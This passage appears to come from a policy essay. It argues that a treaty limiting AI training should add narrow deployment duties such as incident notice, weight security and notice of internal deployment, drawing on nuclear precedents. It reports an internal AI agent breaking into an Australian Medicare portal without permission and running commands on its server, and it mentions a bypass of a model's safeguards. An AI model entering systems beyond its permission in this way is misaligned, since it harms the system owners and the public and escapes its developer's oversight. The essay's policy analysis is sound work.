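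Enforcement also depends on what developers choose to reveal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell and other signatories to an open letter complain that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. The AI Office is hiring 38 more people, but it must supervise companies whose staff, records and computers are mostly in other countries.

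The companies' home government may also object. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened "a very big price". A fine on OpenAI could bring the same response. The EU can still impose such a fine, but a smaller country might not dare to.

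China's controls at home are broad. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, and let officials order technical measures against foreign services that do not comply. The rules do not apply to a Chinese company that offers its model only to people abroad, so they give foreign users of Chinese models little protection.

Since 15 July 2026, China has also had rules for human-like AI services, such as chatbots that act as friends or romantic partners. The December 2025 draft, which may differ in detail from the final text, required providers to remind users that they were talking to a machine, and to remind them again after two hours of continuous use. It also required a person to take over the conversation if a user talked of suicide, and large services to undergo a security assessment. These rules address emotional dependence and self-harm, which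 no limit on training compute would reduce much, and a Chinese regulator can enforce them on the companies that serve Chinese users.

American states regulate some of the same harms. California requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and users injured by a violation can sue. Its law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law's definition of such an incident mostly covers death, injury and catastrophic risk, and the reports go to a California office that has no general duty to warn foreign governments.

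### How contested deployment really is

Supporters of a training-only treaty argue that states disagree too much about deployment to regulate it together. The claim is well founded for rules about content and particular sectors. Chinese providers must keep politically forbidden material out of their answers, while an American government that imposed the same rule would violate the Constitution. Even the 27 EU members, which already share a parliament and court, have postponed their common rules for high-risk uses. The new dates are December 2027 for most such systems and August 2028 for those built into regulated products (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026).

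On other subjects, the laws are much more alike. The EU and China both require labels on AI-generated content. The EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material since 2 December 2026, and such material was already illegal in Britain, China and the United States. The EU and California require reports of serious AI incidents, and New York soon will. China has deadlines for reporting serious cybersecurity incidents of any kind.

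States can exchange a technical format or a warning even if they use it for different purposes. A label on AI-generated content, for example, may help a European reader recognise a fake and also help a Chinese official trace a forbidden joke. Disagreement over speech, work and policing is a good reason to keep those subjects out of a treaty, but it does little to justify leaving out notice of a break-in.

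### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from an Australian institute and failed. It then turned to a separate portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public reporting page. It read parts of the portal's program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records.

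The agent was internal and lacked the safeguards that public models usually have. No customer had bought it, so a law limited to products on the market might not have applied to it. The table gives the dates in Australian time.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 54 |
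| 10 September | OpenAI emails the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | The government announces it | 97 |

OpenAI had sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, where it went unread for about 36 hours. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters that he was deeply disappointed by the company's delay. He said investigators would also ask why government systems had missed the intrusion.

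An international duty to give notice would have shortened the second part of the delay. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI has signed, gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. If that deadline had run from 12 August, the Australian government would have heard by 17 August, 24 days earlier than it did. If each government also had a contact point that forwarded such warnings immediately, the prime minister's office could have known 33 days earlier.

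The duty to give notice would not have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI found the breach only when it went back over billions of training and evaluation runs. Shortening that delay would take better monitoring of agents while they run. Australian officials rated the incident as low in impact, and Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles calling it "relatively minor". If the treaty required notice only of incidents that caused serious damage, OpenAI could have kept quiet. It would be better to require notice whenever a developer's agent enters a system in another country without permission.

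Australia may be able to get much of this on its own. It is considering compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI told a parliamentary inquiry it would welcome, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. The company sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, from the United States to testify. He said its response "was not good enough" and that it should have told those affected sooner, even with incomplete information.

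A developer with no customers in Australia would have less reason to cooperate. OpenAI has also warned more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents of this kind, and many of their governments have no AI regulator. An international duty would give all of them the same right to a warning and give developers one deadline instead of many.

Europe's experience suggests that a reporting law helps. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their July incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The comparison with Australia is imperfect, because the attack on Hugging Face was much more serious and the company had discovered it independently. Virkkunen also complained later that she had read about some cases in the press, which shows that the European duty does not guarantee full reporting.

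### The interruption of Fable 5

The second case began when a government acted too abruptly for its partners. The American export-control order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026. It applied to foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, so the company disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying (Anthropic, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

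The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The company, which was assessing its own product, reported that the technique revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

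CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that the US government restored access to Mythos 5 for some trusted American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Anthropic planned to start restoring access the next day, 19 days after the order. In return, the company agreed to look for security risks, work with the US government on future releases and tell it about malicious activity, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The published terms do not mention telling other governments.

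A spokesman for the European Commission said emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners". The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* collects proposals from European researchers. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute doubts that Europe could build models as good as the foreign ones, and proposes securing access to those through contracts, data-centre investments and the threat of trade measures.

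An international duty might have required Washington to explain the order to affected governments within, say, three days, and to give hospitals and other essential services time to switch to another model. Such a duty probably would not have prevented the interruption. A government that believed a model was helping foreign attackers would hardly accept a duty to keep it running, and most treaties let members make exceptions for national security.

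A treaty covering deployment would more likely help by giving other governments information. Those whose citizens used Fable 5 needed to know about the bypass if it was dangerous, and if it was trivial, an explanation would have let them challenge the order with evidence. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts, but American law could provide that process without a treaty.

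The two cases also show that national law can contain some cross-border harm from deployment, but that most of the power belongs to the country where the developer is based. The United States could cut off access to a model worldwide within hours because an American company ran it and had kept the weights private. Australia could not even find out that an American company's agent had entered Australia's own computers.

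### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI already covers the whole life of an AI system. The Council, a human-rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened the convention for signature in September 2024, and the EU, the United States and Britain signed on the first day. The convention takes effect after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council members. It had not reached that number by the end of 2025, and whether it has since is unconfirmed.

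States that ratify the convention must protect human dignity, equality and privacy, make AI systems transparent and reliable, and hold someone accountable for harm. They must also assess risks and give people a way to complain. It contains no compute threshold, no deadline for reporting an incident and no penalties. Governments report to a conference of the members on how they have carried out these duties.

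The convention is stricter about governments than about companies. A state must apply the principles when its own authorities, or companies acting for them, use AI. For other private companies, the state can either apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". States need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope altogether. Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

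Even if the convention had bound both the United States and Australia, it would have changed little in either case. Its testing clause might have covered the Medicare agent, but it would not have required OpenAI to warn the Australian government by a certain date. In the Fable 5 case, the US government could have relied on the convention's national security exemption.

The convention shows that governments with different legal systems can agree on a treaty about deployment, but they left much open to reach that agreement. Critics of a training-only treaty therefore cannot cite it as proof that states would accept strict common rules on use. A short list of precise duties, such as giving notice within five days, might protect people better than broad principles for every stage.

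### Nuclear material, reactor safety and Chernobyl

States have divided the regulation of nuclear power in much the way supporters of a training-only treaty would divide the regulation of AI. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the IAEA, which checks that nobody diverts uranium or plutonium from peaceful uses to weapons. The safety of a power station remained the responsibility of the country that licensed it.

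The Chernobyl disaster exposed a weakness in this division. A reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, instruments at a Swedish power station detected radioactive material, and the Soviet government announced the accident that evening. By then, the wind had carried fallout over several countries that had received no warning.

States adopted two conventions that September, five months after the explosion. One requires a government to notify others immediately of an accident that may send a significant amount of radioactive material across a border. The other covers emergency assistance. Experts at the IAEA had already written guidelines on both subjects, which gave the negotiators a starting point. The Convention on Nuclear Safety followed in 1994. It leaves responsibility for a nuclear power station with the state where the station is located, and requires governments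 to review each other's safety reports at regular meetings.

A separate 1980 convention requires states to protect nuclear material from theft during international transport. An amendment that took effect in 2016 extends this requirement to material being used or stored within a country.

| Nuclear arrangement | Who is mainly responsible | Nearest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on uranium and plutonium | International inspectors | Inspection of chips and large training runs |
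| Safe operation of power stations | National regulators, with reviews by other governments | Rules for hospitals, employers and other users |
| Notice of accidents with effects abroad | The state where the accident happens | Notice when a developer's agent enters foreign systems |
| Protection against theft | Each state, to a common standard | Security of model weights |

The nuclear precedent supports a treaty that inspects training strictly and adds a few duties that apply after training. It also suggests that these duties can be quite narrow, since countries could receive warnings of reactor explosions without letting foreigners decide how their own reactors should operate.

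The comparison with nuclear power is limited, though, because a reactor stays in one place while anyone can copy a model's weights. Fallout also reveals an accident to the neighbours, while a break-in by an AI agent may leave no sign that the victim recognises. Kwon agreed with the Australian inquiry that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. A duty to give notice of AI incidents therefore relies more on the developer's honesty than a similar duty for nuclear accidents does.

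Governments do not always admit to an accident, even when other countries detect signs of it. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and researchers traced its likely source to the southern Urals. Russia denied that there had been an accident at its nuclear plant there. An AI treaty would need more than a promise to report incidents. It could, for example, protect whistleblowers and give inspectors the right to examine a developer's logs after a suspected incident.

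### A short list of deployment duties

A training treaty could add three duties for developers whose models exceed its compute threshold. The deadlines and conditions in the table are examples of what negotiators might choose.

| Duty | When it applies | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Incident notice | Its agent enters a system in another country without permission, or escapes its control | Within five days of finding out, tell a contact point in the affected country and its own government |
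| Security of weights | From the start of training until the developer deliberately publishes the weights | Protect them to a common standard and report any theft |
| Notice of internal deployment | Before staff or automated systems first use the model for work | Tell its own government and the treaty body what the model can access |

Incident notices would help countries without large developers the most. The developer should notify the affected country directly, because a government competing for leadership in AI may want to hide its companies' mistakes. The first notice could be short, with details to follow. OpenAI's list of more than 100 organisations shows that such notices could be numerous but manageable.

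The security duty protects the limit on training itself, because someone who steals a model's weights can get the model without training it. States may refuse to let foreigners examine their best companies' defences, so national inspectors might have to check them, with reviews by other governments as in nuclear safety. The duty would not settle whether developers may publish their weights. States disagree about that, but the question would be less urgent if a treaty limited the training of dangerous models.

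If developers had to give notice of internal deployment, inspectors would know when a model began to have effects outside the training run. They could ask in advance whether an agent had access to the internet and which safeguards the developer had switched off. They might have questioned OpenAI about its agents before one of them reached the Medicare portal, though notice alone would not have stopped that agent. If ten developers each deployed four models internally in a year, the treaty body would receive only 40 notices.

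Governments would probably exempt military models. Companies would fear that the body might leak their plans, so a notice could be confidential and omit the model's design. It would still reveal roughly how far ahead a company was, which would make this duty harder to negotiate than the other two.

All three duties apply to developers that a training treaty would already inspect. Each government would still set its own rules for hospitals, employers and the police. Trager and colleagues' certification scheme could cover those national rules later, if enough states wanted a common minimum.

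These duties, like the limit on training, would do little about most deepfake fraud. Victims need faster cooperation between police forces and banks, whatever software the fraudster used. The Budapest Convention is a better place to arrange that cooperation than a treaty about large AI models.

Negotiators also have to decide whether to put the duties in the training treaty or in a separate agreement. A single treaty would let the same inspectors check everything, but a dispute over training limits could then delay incident notices for years. After Chernobyl, states put the duty to notify in a separate convention, which governments could join whatever they thought of other nuclear treaties. A separate agreement would also suit notice of AI incidents, which the United States and China have already begun to discuss. Weight security and notice of internal deployment belong in the training treaty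 because they depend on its threshold and inspectors.
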